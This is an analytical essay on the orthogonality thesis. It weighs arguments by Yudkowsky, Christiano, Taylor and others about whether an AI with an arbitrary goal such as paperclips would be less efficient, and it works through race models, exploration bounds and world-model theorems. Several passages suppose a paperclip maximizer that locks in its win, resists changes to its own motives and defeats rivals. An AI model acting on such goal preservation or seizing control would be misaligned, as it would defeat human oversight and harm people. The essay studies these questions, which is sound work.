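Essays on this subject rarely name such tests, so these are welcome, but they need more detail. One commenter had trouble making the claim concrete enough to bet on. "Perfectly" is also too strict, since a machine whose idea of a paperclip shifted slightly would still be a paperclip maximizer. An agent that seeks intelligence as a means will usually behave like one that seeks it as an end, so a good test would have to make the agent choose between becoming more intelligent and achieving its original goal.

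### Lock-in and ants

The essay calls lock-in the strongest objection to its view. A paperclip maximizer would have to win only once, and could then stop any rival from arising. The essay answers that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and watch for threats that it couldn't fully predict. But these tasks give the winner only an instrumental reason to stay intelligent, and it could do them all for the sake of paperclips.

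The essay's better point is that real neural networks are not tidy utility maximizers with goals that nothing can disturb. An agent with no competitors left might still change its goal if it didn't meet the conditions in Everitt and colleagues' theorem. Its parts might also compete with one another. Berglas expects any part that improved itself to dominate the rest, and Christiano has suggested that a powerful agent might need constant effort to stop internal processes from spreading for their own sake. Neither Berglas nor Christiano shows that this effort would fail.

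Another commenter doubted that competition favours intelligence at all, arguing that ants are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings well, even though evolution improves them slowly. The commenter added that small programs could replicate using very few resources, mutate quickly and copy useful mechanisms from their competitors, so huge numbers of them might defeat a few very intelligent agents. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

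That may be true of ants, but it doesn't answer the point about programs, which could adapt much faster. An agent also doesn't have to rule the universe to survive in it. Ants have lived alongside much more intelligent animals for millions of years without becoming any more interested in intelligence.

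## Does having a strange goal make an agent less efficient?

An agent that manages to keep its goal might still think more slowly because of it than agents with other goals, or need a bigger computer to match them. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that these disadvantages aren't necessary, because for every tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it without being more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. His main argument is about people who make paperclips for money.

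### From "paid to" to "wants to"

In the example on Arbital, aliens offer us enormous wealth for every paperclip. The argument has four steps:

1. If aliens paid us enough, we could work out how to make a great many paperclips.
2. To do this, we would have to answer two questions: how many paperclips would a given plan produce, and which plan would produce the most?
3. The answers don't depend on why anyone is asking.
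4. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake could therefore answer these questions as well as we could, and then carry out the best plan.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is the doubtful one. Both agents face the same questions, but they may not be equally good at answering them. The people whom the aliens pay are already curious, patient and able to cooperate, perhaps partly because of other things they want. Paying them adds a task and leaves those other desires in place. Step 4 removes the desires and assumes that the mind works as well without them. A commenter on Arbital raised a similar doubt, saying that the argument seemed to compare how hard different goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to hold.

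Yudkowsky describes one way step 4 could fail. Perhaps a machine that wants paperclips needs a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot makes it worse at thinking about other things. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need the blind spot, because it could agree that paperclips were pointless and still make them for the money. The paid machine could then become far more intelligent than the one that wanted paperclips, and the strong form would be false.

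There seems to be no reason why an agent would have to be ignorant of certain facts to pursue a strange goal efficiently. A paperclip maximizer can know that humans find paperclips pointless, and that its goal began as somebody's mistake, without changing its estimate of how many paperclips a factory will make. This knowledge would interfere only if it could motivate the machine by itself. Anyone who believes that some moral truths motivate every agent has to show that it can.

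Curiosity raises a more serious objection. People study physics partly because they enjoy it, and an agent that had to justify every experiment by the paperclips it would produce might skip those with no foreseeable use. Arbital answers that anyone who expects the maximizer to neglect electromagnetism is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the maximizer does. If open-ended research leads to more paperclips in the long run, an intelligent maximizer will know this and do the research.

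This answer covers which plans an agent chooses but leaves out the time it spends choosing them. Suppose a curious agent investigates every oddity without hesitation, while the maximizer spends one minute deciding for every 99 minutes investigating. The maximizer loses 1 per cent of its time. But it could make a habit of investigating oddities, treating the means almost as if it were an end, and reconsider only once every thousand oddities. That would cut the loss to about 0.001 per cent.

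*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that an agent can be curious without wanting knowledge for its own sake, but argues that a dumb goal carries a "compute penalty" anyway. According to the essay, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer has to do all of the following:

- learn enough physics, biology, economics and strategy to defeat its rivals
- keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changes
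- go on wanting paperclips after learning that the goal was an accident
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive
- defend its future against competitors that aim directly at general power.

An agent with any ambitious goal would have to learn physics and fend off competitors. An agent that wants paperclips must also translate between atoms and paperclips, which some other agents might not have to do. But a machine that made paperclips for pay would have to do the same translation, since the aliens pay only for real paperclips. The extra work therefore comes from the goal itself, and the strong form allows for that.

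It would matter if we compared the paperclip maximizer with an agent that had a different goal. Arbital's statement of the strong form doesn't include that comparison, but Yudkowsky made it when discussing the thesis with Christiano in the comments.

### Ninety-five per cent efficiency

Christiano said he was surprised by how confident people who had voted on the thesis were. Yudkowsky had given it a probability of 99 per cent. Christiano called this "clearly crazy" if the thesis requires high efficiency. If 50 per cent efficiency were enough, he would call the thesis "very likely", but he still thought 99 per cent was far too high.

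Yudkowsky's test required 95 per cent of any other agent's efficiency, while Christiano's required the share to approach 100 per cent as systems became more sophisticated. To see how these tests differ, suppose that handling its goal costs an agent either a fixed 10 million operations or a constant 4 per cent of all its operations:

| Total operations | Share left after the fixed cost | Share left after the 4 per cent cost |
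|---|---:|---:|
| 100 million | 90% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 99% | 96% |
| 1 trillion | 99.999% | 96% |

The fixed overhead fails Yudkowsky's test on the smallest machine but hardly matters on the largest. The 4 per cent overhead passes his test but fails Christiano's on every machine. Refuting the strong form by the stricter standard therefore requires an overhead that grows with the agent, and Christiano suggested three.

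One is the effort of internal discipline. A powerful agent might contain many processes that compete for its resources, and those best at spreading would take over unless the agent held them back. An agent that wanted only to expand its influence could let this competition change its character and save that effort. Christiano wasn't sure about this, because an agent might need the same discipline to behave competently at all. Similarly, a company whose departments cared only about hiring more staff would be bad at making products or a profit.

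The most useful algorithms might also be fundamentally ways of optimising sensory input. An agent that cared about the outside world might then have to spend a constant share of its resources redirecting these algorithms. This would put an agent that wanted paperclips and one that wanted human welfare at the same disadvantage to an agent that wanted a high number on a sensor. Christiano thought this might even be the same problem as internal discipline, described differently.

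His remaining suggestion concerns the resources an agent uses to carry information about its goal. Suppose only one part in a billion of an agent's memory describes its goal. An agent with 10^15 bits of memory would then use a million bits for the description. If these bits were spread evenly, a component with a billion bits would hold just one of them, and most smaller components would hold none. Those components could do only generic work, such as arithmetic or recognising shapes.

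The strong form seems to need a very large amount of generic work of this kind. If components at every level had to suit the goal, an agent with a complex goal would have to do slightly more work than one with a simple goal. Human institutions suggest that much of the work can be generic, since the same power station can supply both a hospital and a casino. But some large parts of a mind may have to decide what to think about next, and that work, unlike supplying power, may depend on the goal.

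Christiano didn't claim that any of these inefficiencies was real. He thought his examples mattered less than how little anyone understands the question, and said he wouldn't be especially confident in the thesis even if he couldn't think of a counterexample.

### What a 5 per cent deficit would do

Yudkowsky thought that an agent with human values and 95 per cent efficiency would be at little disadvantage when colonising galaxies or competing with other AIs on Earth. Christiano tested this with a toy model in which two projects race to build a powerful AI and the more productive one takes over the world.

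In his model, productivity varies at random and follows a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. One standard deviation is a factor of two, so about two-thirds of projects have between half and double the typical productivity. If one project has a 5 per cent disadvantage, we can work out its chance of winning as follows:

1. The disadvantage lowers the logarithm of its productivity by 0.051, because ln 0.95 = −0.051.
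2. The logarithm of each project's productivity has a standard deviation of ln 2, or 0.693.
3. The difference between two independent projects has a standard deviation of 0.693 × √2 = 0.980.
4. The disadvantaged project therefore starts 0.051 / 0.980 = 0.052 standard deviations behind.
5. The chance that luck makes up a gap of that size is about 48 per cent.

Without the disadvantage it would have been 50 per cent, so the inefficiency costs the project about two percentage points. Christiano noted that the cost would be greater if productivity varied less, if the luck averaged out over time, or if more projects took part. His assumptions give these figures:

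| Race | Chance with equal efficiency | Chance with a 5 per cent deficit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two projects, productivity varies by a factor of 2 | 50% | 48% |
| Two projects, productivity varies by a factor of 1.1 | 50% | 35% |
| Two projects, luck averages out over 100 independent rounds | 50% | 30% |
| Ten projects, productivity varies by a factor of 2 | 10% | 8.9% |

After combining the model with his other views, Christiano estimated the overall loss at perhaps tenths of a percent, which he called regrettable but far from catastrophic. He hoped that even a little coordination between projects would prevent it.

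He still preferred the stricter standard, because people easily persuade themselves that an approach is 10 per cent as effective as another when it is only 0.0001 per cent as effective. In the original race, a project with 10 per cent efficiency would win about one time in a hundred, while one with 0.0001 per cent would essentially never win.

In this model, whether the strong form is true is also a separate question from how much it matters. A permanent 1 per cent penalty for wanting paperclips would refute the version Christiano had in mind, but it would hardly be noticeable in a single race between two projects.

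### Intelligence plus goal

Jessica Taylor reads the strong form as a claim about description length:

description length of an agent ≈ description length of its intelligence + description length of its goal + a constant

Suppose a certain level of intelligence takes 10 million bits to specify, paperclips take 20,000 and human welfare takes 1 million. According to the formula, the paperclip maximizer takes about 10.02 million bits and the welfare maximizer about 11 million, plus the same constant for each.

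If a planner at that level can accept any goal as an input, the total need not be much more than the sum, because a programmer can attach the goal to the planner. The total can be less than the sum if the planner and the goal share information. The planner has to predict people, so it may already contain 300,000 bits about what minds are that the description of welfare also needs. The welfare maximizer would then take only 10.7 million bits. Taylor's own example is a mind that understands the world by matching it to algebraic structures. Such a mind would need few extra bits to add goals about those structures.

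Taylor concludes that some combinations of intelligence and goals are more natural than others, and that the strong form is therefore false. This refutes the formula if we read it as an equation, but Yudkowsky's strong form requires only that an agent be no more complicated than its goal demands. A welfare goal may add less complexity to an agent that already has the concept of welfare, but that doesn't make the paperclip maximizer any more complicated. A superintelligence would also need the concept of a paperclip to understand an office, so the paperclip goal could add less complexity too.

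A longer description also doesn't have to make an agent slower. Even an extra million bits would fill only a billionth of a 10^15-bit memory.

The 2026 post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* raises nearly the same objection as the forum post about the thermostat, using a worm whose 302 neurons can't represent the idea of a job. The post claims that this refutes the orthogonality thesis. A commenter replied that how hard a goal is to represent is part of how tractable it is. The payment argument supports the commenter, because paying the worm couldn't make it get a job either.

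The same reasoning applies to a trickier goal from another online discussion, which is to fill the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal is short to state, but an agent with this goal would have to keep the false belief from affecting its engineering, which could take a lot of extra machinery. However, the aliens would have just as much trouble paying a competent engineer to believe sincerely that 4 is prime. The goal also specifies what the agent thinks, not only what it produces, so Yudkowsky's thesis doesn't cover it.

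### Bounded rationality and logical induction

Taylor's obliqueness thesis rejects both the strong form and convergence on one goal. It implies that some parts of an agent change with intelligence but don't end up the same in every agent.

Taylor's main argument starts from the limited computing power of real agents. If a decision depends on 300 yes-or-no facts, an exact calculation of expected utility may have to consider 2^300 cases, which no physical agent can do. Real agents therefore use shortcuts, and the less intelligent ones tend to have inconsistent preferences. More intelligent agents have reason to make their preferences consistent, because others can exploit inconsistencies such as circular preferences. Values therefore tend to change as intelligence grows, and Taylor thinks it would be awkward to combine great intelligence with very inconsistent values, or little intelligence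 with perfectly consistent ones.

This is a good argument against the claim that any set of preferences can go with any level of intelligence. But consistency limits the form of an agent's preferences more than their content. Wanting only paperclips or only staples is perfectly consistent, so agents could become more consistent and still want either.

Taylor also uses logical induction, which MIRI researchers developed to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a betting market in which a growing number of programs bet on statements such as "the trillionth digit of pi is 7", and the market price serves as the probability. Before anyone calculates the digit, a sensible price is about 0.1. A theorem prover gradually settles the bets.

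The axioms neither prove nor refute some statements, so the theorem prover never settles them. The market's final probabilities for these statements can depend on how it was set up, so more thinking doesn't lead every such system to the same beliefs. Trading still changes the probabilities. If such a statement starts at 0.3 and its negation at 0.4, trading will push their total towards 1, and they might end at 0.45 and 0.55.

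Taylor imagines adding symbols for utility to the language of the market's bets. The system's judgements about how good outcomes are would then shift as it reasoned, much like its beliefs about unprovable statements. These judgements would not be fixed from the start and would differ between systems.

This shows that someone could build an agent whose values and beliefs develop together, but not that every efficient agent must be like this. A designer could define utility as the number of paperclips and use the market only to estimate that number. More thinking would then change the estimates but not the definition. A commenter also pointed out that if the best way to pursue a goal depends on an unprovable statement, the difficulty comes from the goal itself, and an agent paid to pursue that goal would face it too.

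Taylor is more persuasive about agents that start with a crude division between beliefs and values. When such an agent runs on a large enough computer, one of its internal processes may be a better-designed agent with its own goals, and may take over. A reader replied that an agent could have a kind of immune system against such takeovers. It would use some resources, but a paperclip maximizer and a welfare maximizer would both need one.

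### Trading beliefs for utilities

Another of Taylor's arguments relies on the fact that two agents with different beliefs and different values can make exactly the same choices. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has to build a factory in either the north or the south. It thinks there is an even chance that the nearest iron is in each direction, and expects these numbers of paperclips:

| Plan | Iron in the north | Iron in the south | Expected total |
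|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Build in the north | 60 | 10 | 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 |
| Build in the south | 20 | 40 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 |

It builds in the north. A second agent thinks that iron in the south is twice as likely as iron in the north, so its probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If it also counted paperclips equally, it would expect about 26.7 from building in the north and 33.3 from building in the south, and would choose the south. But suppose it values a paperclip only half as much if the iron is in the south:

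- Building in the north scores 1/3 × 60 + 2/3 × 5 = 23.3.
- Building in the south scores 1/3 × 20 + 2/3 × 20 = 20.

The second agent therefore builds in the north too. Both of its scores are the first agent's scores divided by 1.5, so the two agents would rank any other plan in the same way. In general, if we multiply the probability of each world w by some positive number k(w), and divide every utility in that world by the same number, the two changes cancel:

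P(w) × k(w) × U(plan, w) / k(w) = P(w) × U(plan, w)

Rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1 multiplies every plan's score by the same factor. The agents also respond to evidence the same way. If a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time reports iron in the south, both will switch to building there.

Taylor argues that values probably aren't independent of intelligence, because beliefs clearly aren't and we can exchange beliefs for values in this way. Taylor considers this argument weaker than the one from limited computing power, and the example shows why. The second agent's utility has to depend on where the iron is as well as on the number of paperclips. Twenty paperclips are worth 20 points to it if the iron is in the north and 10 if the iron is in the south. We can't make the exchange if we know that an agent values every paperclip equally.

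Demski's *probability is real and value is complex* describes a more general exchange, Jeffrey-Bolker rotation. In the post's example, a traveller can go left or right and considers two worlds equally likely. In one, the left path leads to a golden city (worth 1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the left path leads to a swamp (−0.5) and the right path to a pleasant village (0.5). The traveller goes left, because the city matters most. After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left appears to be evidence of the swamp, raising its probability from 50 to about 75 per cent. But the value of the city also rises, to about 3.7, so the traveller still goes left.

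One commenter called this a cool mathematical trick and doubted it was more than that. In reply to similar doubts, Demski said that some theories of choice forbid the exchange, but only by what he considers cheating. Whether or not he is right, an exchange that leaves every choice the same can't make either agent better at achieving its goal.

Outside such models, people can sometimes tell which description is correct. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes two billionaires who at first give AI safety research a 0.001 per cent chance of success and value success as highly as saving 10 billion lives. The expected value is 100,000 lives, and both prefer to fund malaria nets. April then raises her estimate of the chance to 10 per cent, which raises the expected value to 1 billion lives. Autumn keeps her original estimate but comes to care more about future generations.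 If she valued success at 100 trillion lives, she would reach the same expected value as April. We could tell them apart by asking each to bet on whether the research will work.

For agents with limited computing power, the exchange between probabilities and values also takes extra work. *Why can't we use wrong probabilities in real life?* gives the example of a founder who would feel better believing in a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion than in a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion. Both are worth $900 million on average. But the founder also uses the probability to decide whether to keep some savings or look for another job, and would have to adjust the values in all those decisions to cancel the error. An agent can use accurate beliefs for many purposes without a separate correction each time. This gives a real agent a reason to keep its beliefs and values at least partly separate,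 which favours the orthogonality thesis.

### What behaviour can't show

Testing the strong form by giving agents different goals and measuring how well they do isn't easy, because we have to know what an agent's goal is to measure how good it is at achieving it. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can't infer an agent's goal from its behaviour alone.

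Suppose a machine makes 1,000 paperclips an hour. It might want paperclips and plan perfectly, or it might hate paperclips and always choose the action that is worst by its own standards. Both descriptions predict the same actions in every situation, so watching the machine in new situations can't show which is correct. We also can't reject the second description for being more complicated, because reversing both the goal and the planning method in the first produces it with hardly any extra code.

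People often agree about who wants what and who is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which we can't have learned from behaviour alone. Even with these assumptions, it is hard to work out exactly what people want. For example, the final digits of people's social security numbers can influence how much they offer for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. To describe accurately what these people want, we would have to work out how much of each offer is a mistake.

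This affects Yudkowsky's 95 per cent test. If one machine makes 950 paperclips while another, with the same resources and an equally difficult task, makes 1,000 staples, the paperclip machine may be 5 per cent less efficient, or it may be equally efficient but spend 5 per cent of its effort on another goal. To find out which, researchers would have to look at how it makes decisions as well as what it produces.

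### If the strong form is false

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and ethics, asked Taylor how much difference obliqueness would make in practice. He argued that as long as mature superintelligences don't all end up with the same values, and only some of those values could count as ours, which ones they have matters as much as ever. He also thought that other researchers had recognised similar complications early on. For example, Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should follow what humanity would want if we knew more and had thought longer, which already allows for values that change.

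Taylor disagreed that it matters as much as ever. On the oblique view, we have less influence over what a superintelligence wants, and our present values could affect it only after being translated in a way that would alter them. Wei Dai answered that someone might still find a general method for translating values from one picture of the world to another, and that the failure to find one so far is weak evidence that none exists. Taylor thinks any method would have to distort our values somewhat, and that the choice between distortions would depend on what we value.

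Wei Dai is right that intelligence can influence goals without determining them. But this doesn't support the strong form, because agents could end up with many different values even if some of those values made them less efficient.

The strong form claims only that an efficient paperclip maximizer is possible, so finding inefficient ones wouldn't refute it. A refutation would have to show that, for some tractable goal, every agent that wants the goal for its own sake must be less efficient than an agent pursuing it for pay could be. Computer scientists have proved limits of this kind for other tasks. For example, any method of sorting 1,000 names by comparing them in pairs sometimes needs at least 8,530 comparisons. Nobody has proved anything similar about wanting paperclips, and a proof would first need a precise definition of "wanting".

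Repeated failure would be weaker evidence. If researchers tried many designs and agents with one kind of goal always needed 10 per cent more computing power, and the gap didn't shrink as the designs improved, it would be reasonable to doubt the strong form. They would have to compare the computing power used by the finished agents rather than the amount used in training, because an agent can take a lot of computing power to train and still run efficiently.

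The payment argument also limits how large the penalty could be in practice. If agents that wanted something else were much better at making paperclips, a paperclip maximizer could employ them. Suppose they could make 1,000 paperclips with resources the maximizer could turn into only 500. If their wages and supervision used up a tenth of those resources, the maximizer would get 900 paperclips by hiring them. This works only if the maximizer can control its employees, which may be difficult if they are more intelligent than it is.

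Most of the disadvantages that Christiano or Taylor describes would affect an agent that pursued human welfare as well as one that pursued paperclips, and none clearly affects only the paperclip agent. The agents that avoided them would be those that wanted high sensor readings or more influence for themselves. The burden of carrying information about a goal would probably be greater for the agent pursuing human welfare, because human welfare takes longer to describe. Christiano also thought that if the thesis failed, it was much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, but he gave no reason.

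## Do some goals make capabilities easier to learn?

An efficient agent can be possible even if no practical learning process would produce it. Engineers rarely write capable AI systems line by line. They start with a system that can do very little and let it improve through experience, and how fast it improves depends partly on what they reward. If agents learn much faster with some goals than with others, capable agents will tend to have those goals. That would matter for the likelihood and trainability claims even if, as Yudkowsky's strong form says, an efficient agent could exist for every tractable goal.

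### Twenty choices in a row

Imagine two robots, Agent A and Agent B, that each have to get through a corridor with 20 junctions. At each junction they can turn left or right, and a wrong turn sends them back to the start. Agent A wants only to reach the end, and gets a reward only there. Agent B wants to make correct turns, and gets a reward for each one.

If A guesses at random, its chance of getting through is 1 in 2^20, so it needs about a million attempts on average. B can learn the junctions one at a time. Even if it tries both turns at every junction, it needs at most 2 × 20 = 40 attempts. If it infers that the right turn is correct whenever the left turn is wrong, it needs at most 21.

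At one attempt per second, A takes about 12 days and B takes less than a minute. With 40 junctions, A would take about 35,000 years and B at most 80 seconds.

Both agents end up with the same skill, a list of 20 turns. An engineer could copy B's list into A, so a skilled agent with A's goal is possible and need not be slower or more complicated than B. Their goals would still differ. If someone opened a door straight to the end of the corridor, A would use it, while B would keep to the junctions to collect its rewards.

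A learns slowly partly because its learning method is crude. It ignores where each attempt ended, which it could have used to work out which turn was wrong. But crude exploration is common. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) observed in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that essentially all the standard algorithms then in practical use explored by simple randomisation or a variant of it. They also noted that random exploration can take exponential time to reach a distant reward.

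Goals that provide frequent feedback make capabilities easier to learn, and these needn't be good goals. An AI running a paperclip factory can count its output every few seconds, whereas one trying to improve people's lives may have to wait years to find out whether it succeeded.

A designer who wants a capable robot with A's goal could reward each correct turn at first, then reward only reaching the end once the robot knows the way. This works in the corridor because the same 20 turns serve both goals. In other cases, a skill learned for one goal may be of little use for the next.

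### Planners and policies

*Orthogonality is expensive* explains why engineers often build agents whose skills are tied to one goal. A planner with a replaceable goal has to work out the consequences of its actions every time it acts. An agent that learns a policy does much of this work in advance, so it needs much less computation when it acts, but the goal becomes part of what it has learned.

Some agents are even more specialised. In the original deep Q-learning systems, training on reward shaped everything the system learned about its surroundings. Millidge argues that such a system ignores information irrelevant to its reward and can't recover it if its goal changes.

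A delivery robot shows what is at stake. Suppose it works in a building with 100 rooms, each with four doors. It could store any of the following:

| What the robot stores | Entries | Work for each move |
|---|---:|---|
| Directions to one room | 100 | Look up one entry |
| Directions to every room | 10,000 | Look up one entry |
| A map of where each door leads | 400 | Search for a route |

If the robot only ever delivers to one room, the first option needs the least storage and work. The map needs more of both, and most of its contents are irrelevant to any particular delivery. Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a trade-off, and that we shouldn't expect AI systems to have it by default. The steepness of the trade-off may determine whether the future contains a few general systems or a very large number of specialised ones.

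This is a good argument about flexibility, but it doesn't favour one goal over another, since directions to room 12 take up as much space as directions to room 80. It is also weaker than it might seem for an agent with a single ambitious goal. Once the robot has more than four destinations, the map takes less storage than separate sets of directions. A paperclip maximizer that runs mines, negotiates with suppliers and outwits its rivals has thousands of changing instrumental goals, so it would need something like the map even if its final goal never changed.

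A commenter on the post suggested that large language models fall somewhere in between. They are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which covers most goals humans would have.

### The price of keeping every goal open

Jin and colleagues worked out how much more experience an agent needs if it doesn't know its goal in advance. In their model, the agent first explores an unfamiliar world without receiving any rewards. It then gets a reward function, possibly one chosen to make the task as hard as it can be, and must find a nearly optimal policy using only the data it has already collected.

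The cost depends on four quantities: the number of states the world can be in (S), the number of actions available (A), the number of steps in each attempt (H), and how far from optimal the final policy may be (ε). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of attempts needed is:

- one reward, known in advance: S × A × H² / ε²
- any reward, revealed later: at least S² × A × H² / ε²

Being ready for any goal takes roughly S times as much experience as learning to pursue one, where S is the number of states. In a world with 1,000 states, that is roughly 1,000 times as much. Jin and colleagues also gave a method that needs at most about S² × A × H⁵ / ε² attempts, so their upper and lower bounds differ only in the power of H.

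The extra factor arises because the agent has to learn separate probabilities that it could average over if it had a single goal. Consider a lever that releases one of 1,000 prizes at random. Someone who knows what each prize is worth to them can pull the lever repeatedly and estimate one number, its average payout. If they will find out only later which prizes matter, they have to estimate the chance of getting each one. The proof of the lower bound places choices like this at the ends of a branching tree. There are about S such places, and the agent has to learn about S probabilities for each of the A actions in each place, or about S² × A probabilities in total.

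The method resembles the training of agent B. For each state, the agent invents a reward for reaching that state and learns a policy for getting there. It then mixes these policies to collect data from every part of the world that it has a reasonable chance of reaching. The number of attempts grows as a power of the corridor's length instead of doubling with every junction, so in a long enough corridor this method needs far fewer attempts than guessing. With only 20 junctions, the guaranteed limit on attempts is too loose to be useful.

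Jin and colleagues left open whether the extra factor of S is necessary when the reward comes from a limited list. It mostly isn't, according to Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*. Their paper covers worlds whose rules can change from one step to the next, which raises the power of H to three:

| What the agent must be ready for | Attempts needed, for small ε |
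|---|---:|
| One known reward | S × A × H³ / ε² |
| Any reward from a list fixed in advance | S × A × H³ / ε² |
| Any reward at all | S² × A × H³ / ε² |

The list can grow as fast as any fixed power of S, A and H. But the full saving appears only when the agent needs very high accuracy, because the guarantee for Ridel and Cohen's method also has a smaller term that still contains S². They also proved the lower bound for unrestricted rewards, which confirmed that the best earlier method was close to optimal.

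Most of the extra learning therefore comes from preparing for every conceivable reward, including patternless ones that no physical agent could store in a large world. A designer who wants to choose later among a million sensible goals can avoid much of it.

These results quantify how much more slowly an agent learns when it has not decided on a goal. They don't show that an agent would learn faster if it wanted human welfare than if it wanted paperclips, because the bounds for a known reward are the same whatever the reward is. They also apply only to worlds small enough for an agent to learn about each state separately. A room with 300 lamps that can each be on or off has 2^300 states, so a real agent has to generalise from the few it has seen, and the bounds don't establish how much being undecided slows learning in that case.

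### World models

Preparing for many goals forces an agent to learn how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a converse: an agent that is good at enough long-term goals must already have learned this, even if nobody designed it to. Their theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "go to room 12, then go to room 40, then ring the bell". The number of subgoals in the sequence is the goal's depth. The theorem makes these assumptions:

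- The world has a finite number of states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent can see the complete state of the world, and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that anyone can calculate P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most:

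√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51 and about 0.0105 for one that can handle depth 5,001.

The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, a robot that succeeds in 70 per cent of its attempted jumps can press a red button and then try to succeed in at most k out of 10 jumps, or press a blue button and then try to succeed in more than k.

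1. When k is 6, making more than six successful jumps has a 65 per cent chance, so a good agent presses the blue button.
2. When k is 7, making at most seven has a 62 per cent chance, so it presses the red one.
3. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65 for the chance of a successful jump.

The robot never states a probability, but it needs information about that probability to choose well across all these goals. More jumps make the estimate more precise. The proof uses only a small set of goals, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible one.

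The theorem does not cover agents with short-sighted goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals it must achieve with its very next step, its choices put no limits on the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how good it is. It will turn left if left works 90 per cent of the time and right 80 per cent, and also if the figures are 9 and 8. The proof uses the extreme case in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and the agent's choices reveal nothing. A short-sighted agent might still learn a model of the world, but it can achieve its goals perfectly without one.

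Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a small random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience, then reconstructed the world's rules from the agents' choices. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the reconstructed probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's third assumption. These agents already planned with an explicit model, so the experiment tested whether the method could recover that model. It did not test whether agents designed without a model would acquire one.

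Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random. For random agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that tossed a coin to pick a button would do at least half as well as the best possible agent while knowing nothing about the jump. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) derives a separate guarantee for each transition between states, because general agents are better at some tasks than others.

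According to the theorem, an agent needs to understand its world if it has to achieve varied, distant results, but not if it cares only about the next moment. But making paperclips for the next thousand years involves as much planning as keeping people healthy for that long. Richens and colleagues also point out that an agent with an accurate model of its world can plan for any well-defined objective without further experience. What an agent learns while pursuing one ambitious goal could therefore help it pursue a very different one.

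The theorem covers only agents that are good at many goals, so an agent with a single final goal might still leave large parts of the world unexplored, as Millidge expects. Even agents that are good at many goals can be ignorant of very rare events. The theorem shows that such an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the world's rules, but the agent may not use that information to plan.

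### Curiosity as an end and as a means

An agent that is just starting to learn doesn't yet know which parts of the world matter to its goal, so one that enjoys exploring for its own sake might learn faster than one that wants only paperclips. Yudkowsky replies on Arbital that curiosity can be a means to making paperclips, as with electromagnetism.

An example shows how wanting paperclips can produce curiosity. A factory has an old machine that makes 5 paperclips an hour and a new one that nobody has tried. There is a 40 per cent chance that the new machine makes 10 an hour, and otherwise it makes none. With one hour left, the new machine is expected to make 0.4 × 10 = 4 paperclips, so the agent uses the old one. With ten hours left, it can test the new machine for an hour and then use whichever is better:

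0.4 × (10 × 10) + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 5) = 40 + 27 = 67

Using the old machine throughout would make only 50, so the agent will try the new machine, even though it has no interest in how machines work.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), Rentschler and Roberts tested whether learning systems can acquire this behaviour. They trained agents only to maximise reward, with no bonus for exploring, on gambling problems with several levers and on small grid worlds. The agents still learned to seek information, as long as their worlds had recurring patterns and they could remember what had happened. Removing either the patterns or the memory made the exploration disappear. Agent A in the corridor lacks this kind of memory, since it makes no use of its failures.

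These experiments support Yudkowsky's reply, but they also show that it assumes abilities an agent must first learn. His paperclip maximizer can already estimate, at least as well as we can, which investigations will be useful, and Rentschler and Roberts's agents had to learn to explore through training. An agent that is just starting out has neither ability. An unconditional urge to explore could help it until it can judge what is worth exploring.

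*Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (2020) suggests that evolution discovered curiosity because it encourages useful exploration early in an animal's life. The paper imitates this process with two levels of learning. An outer search tests many small programs that give an agent extra rewards as it explores, and keeps the programs that lead to the most ordinary reward over the agent's lifetime. The search selects for curiosity only as a means to ordinary reward, but the agent is rewarded for curiosity directly and might come to value it for its own sake.

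Curiosity can also waste an agent's time, because an agent that gets a reward whenever something surprises it will get rewards from random noise forever. *MetaCURE* (2020) includes a test in which an agent sees its two position coordinates and a third number, which fluctuates randomly while the agent is inside one circle and is zero everywhere else. The fluctuations contain no information about the agent's task. The paper's exploration reward works roughly like curiosity at first, but later it rewards only information that helps the agent identify its task, and the agent then stops exploring the noisy region.

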